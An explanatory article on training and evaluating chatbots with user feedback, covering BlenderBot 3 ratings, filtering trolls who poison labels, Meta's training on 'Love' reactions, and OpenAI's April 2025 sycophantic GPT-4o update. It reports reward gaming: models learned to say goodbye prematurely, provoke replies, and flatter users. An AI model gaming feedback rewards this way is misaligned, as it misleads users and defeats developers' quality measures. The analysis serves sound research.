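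About half of the users' ratings were thumbs down, but crowdworkers judged 83% of a sample of replies to be good, with three votes per reply. Self-selection could explain much of this gap. For example, if 80% of replies are good and users rate 2% of the good ones and 8% of the bad ones, half of the ratings will be thumbs down even if every user judges correctly. The share of thumbs up is therefore a poor estimate of quality, and it can change just because more of the satisfied users start rating replies.

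Users who pressed thumbs down could choose a reason. Xu and colleagues compared the feedback with the crowdworkers' majority votes:

| User's feedback | Replies that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

A user's thumbs up adds little information, because most unrated replies were also good. A thumbs down is much more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of about 49% of the disliked replies, when each reason for a dislike is weighted by how often users gave it. Some of these users were probably careless or hostile. Others may have known something the crowdworkers didn't, such as the intended meaning of their own ambiguous question.

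The voting rule also affects how reliable users seem. *BlenderBot 3* reports an earlier check in which crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. That check counted a reply as disliked if at least one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which raised agreement with users' dislikes and lowered agreement with their likes.

### Separating helpful users from hostile ones

Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants tried to trick BlenderBot 3 or sent it toxic messages. If such people also rate replies, they can teach a model the opposite of what its developers want. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out these users, whom they call trolls.

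The researchers started with messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers, who gave correct labels, and half were trolls. To make the task difficult, they trained a classifier on only 200 of these messages, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

With real users there is no second rater to compare against, so the filters use a classifier's prediction instead. The program divides the training data into parts, trains on all but one and predicts the labels in the part left out. It can then remove single labels that disagree with the predictions, remove every label from users who disagree too often, or do both. A softer method gives each label the score

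score = αf + (1 − α)g,

where f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. As a worked example, take a label with f = 0.6 and let α be 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.3, it is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the label.

The table gives the final classifier's error rates. The perfect filter removes all of the trolls' data, which is possible only in a simulation:

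| Trolls' behaviour | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both | Soft score | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| The same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
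| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only subtle abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the last, and did little harm when there were no trolls. Removing only suspicious users was less effective, partly because even trolls who reverse most labels get some right.

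All four filters made the classifier worse when trolls labelled subtle abuse as safe. Ju and colleagues point out that the data had no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. The classifier could therefore learn about it only from the trolls' labels, and its predictions could come to match them. Adding some difficult messages with expert labels should help, as it does with the Dawid-Skene method.

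Real users may also leave too few ratings for these filters. BlenderBot 3 received about one rating for every two conversations, so many users would give far fewer than the ten labels in the simulation. Ju and colleagues tested the soft score on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and it found bad messages better than judging each message alone. But they were trying to find people who write bad messages, who may not be the same people who give bad ratings.

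### Signals in the user's next message

Most users never press a rating button, but many reply, and a reply can reveal what they thought of the answer. *WildReward* (2026) reports that, of 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer and 17% were negative, for example because they pointed out an error. Some of the criticism was unfair, such as a complaint about a correct refusal. The purpose of the conversation also matters. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which describes such feedback in its title as "noisy as a learning signal", reports that people testing chatbots have shorter conversations and ask more odd or poorly defined questions than people doing everyday tasks.

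Pang and colleagues looked for simpler signals in 3.1 million BlenderBot replies, such as whether the user answered at all and how long or cheerful the answer was. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply. The chatbot then generated 20 candidates and sent the one with the highest prediction. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost, as judged by crowdworkers. GPT-3.5 judged the other qualities:

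| Signal | Lead over original chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| User answers | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Answer has 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Answer has 5 words or more and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Answer has 5 words or more and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

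Choosing replies that users would probably answer made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into replying. Selecting for long answers produced the largest lead, but also more unfriendly replies. Word count doesn't distinguish answers that show interest from angry tirades.

Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies and still gave a clear lead, but it could also make a chatbot avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day at work. Most signals made the chatbot ask for information more often, in up to 60% of replies compared with 32.5% originally. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. If GPT-3.5 judged 200 replies per signal, which would fit the rounding of the figures, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% is only seven replies.

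### Training on users' reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to replies. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million replies they used to train a classifier, which predicted whether a reply would get a heart. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, so the classifier learned what makes people react, which is only part of what makes a reply good.

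The classifier was an excellent measure of reactions. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. Han and colleagues then used its score as a reward in reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on the judgements of expert annotators. They compared three versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random:

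| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The baseline was about 1,000 hearts per million replies, so the 28% gain is only about 280 more per million. The smaller gain of 9.7% is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to almost 19%.

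Both trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply to a user who hadn't finished. Safety scores fell in both versions. The classifier sometimes penalized proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

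Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's social chatbots, found similar problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the classifier trained on these ratings favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users often pressed thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could predict a rating from the subject. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

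The team used the classifier's predictions of thumbs ratings only as an extra score when choosing generated responses for fine-tuning, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It kept annotators' preferences as the main signal. Using the predictions this way limits how far the model can exploit the classifier's mistakes, because it trains on a fixed set of chosen responses and doesn't keep searching for higher scores.

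### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller report of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback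 probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment. Neither account describes a test of the update without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the users' positive response over the experts' doubts and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

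The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. If users enjoyed flattery, it would have improved these results, just as it could have increased the reward based on thumbs ratings during training.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, have volunteers try some models before release, and change how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

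### Using each group to check the other

User ratings cover what people ask the current model, and there are more of them than any developer could afford to buy. Crowdworkers' conversations can be a poor substitute, as when JUICER's classifier did little better than chance on a deployed chatbot. Users also find faults that nobody thought to include in raters' instructions. But instructed raters can apply a safety rule that users dislike and look up a claim that users can't judge. Developers can also give them catch questions and collect several votes on each response.

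Repeated votes matter less for training than for testing. Nie and colleagues had three annotators choose the more engaging of two responses, then trained one scorer only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen vote per pair. On unanimous test pairs, the trained scorers were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an untrained one. On test pairs labeled with one random vote, the trained scorers got 59.0% and 60.2% and the untrained one got 59.0%, so the improvement barely showed. These were trained annotators judging a matter of taste, and the result may not hold for hostile users or questions of fact. Still, a developer could reasonably train on single votes from users while paying for several votes on each test response.

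A good routine is to send instructed raters samples of replies that users gave a thumbs up, a thumbs down or no rating, without telling the raters which is which. The unrated sample is essential because users don't rate most replies. The developer also has to weight the results by how common each group is. With BlenderBot 3's figures, the share of good replies is 74% in a simple average of the three groups and about 82% in a weighted one.

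When users and paid raters disagree, experts should read the conversation before anyone changes a label. If users dislike a refusal but the request was dangerous, the safety label should stand. If the request was harmless, the users have found a fault in the raters' instructions, and the developer should correct it and have raters judge similar refusals again.

Instructed raters' judgements can also limit the reward a model gets for pleasing users. Han and colleagues suggest counting the reward for hearts only when a reply has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye at the end of a conversation could still earn the reward, but one that interrupts a question would not.

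Xu and colleagues used both crowdworkers' judgements and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. They built a model from these ratings to score replies, then trained the chatbot on the scores with the CRINGE loss. The share of replies that evaluators called good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the users' ratings.
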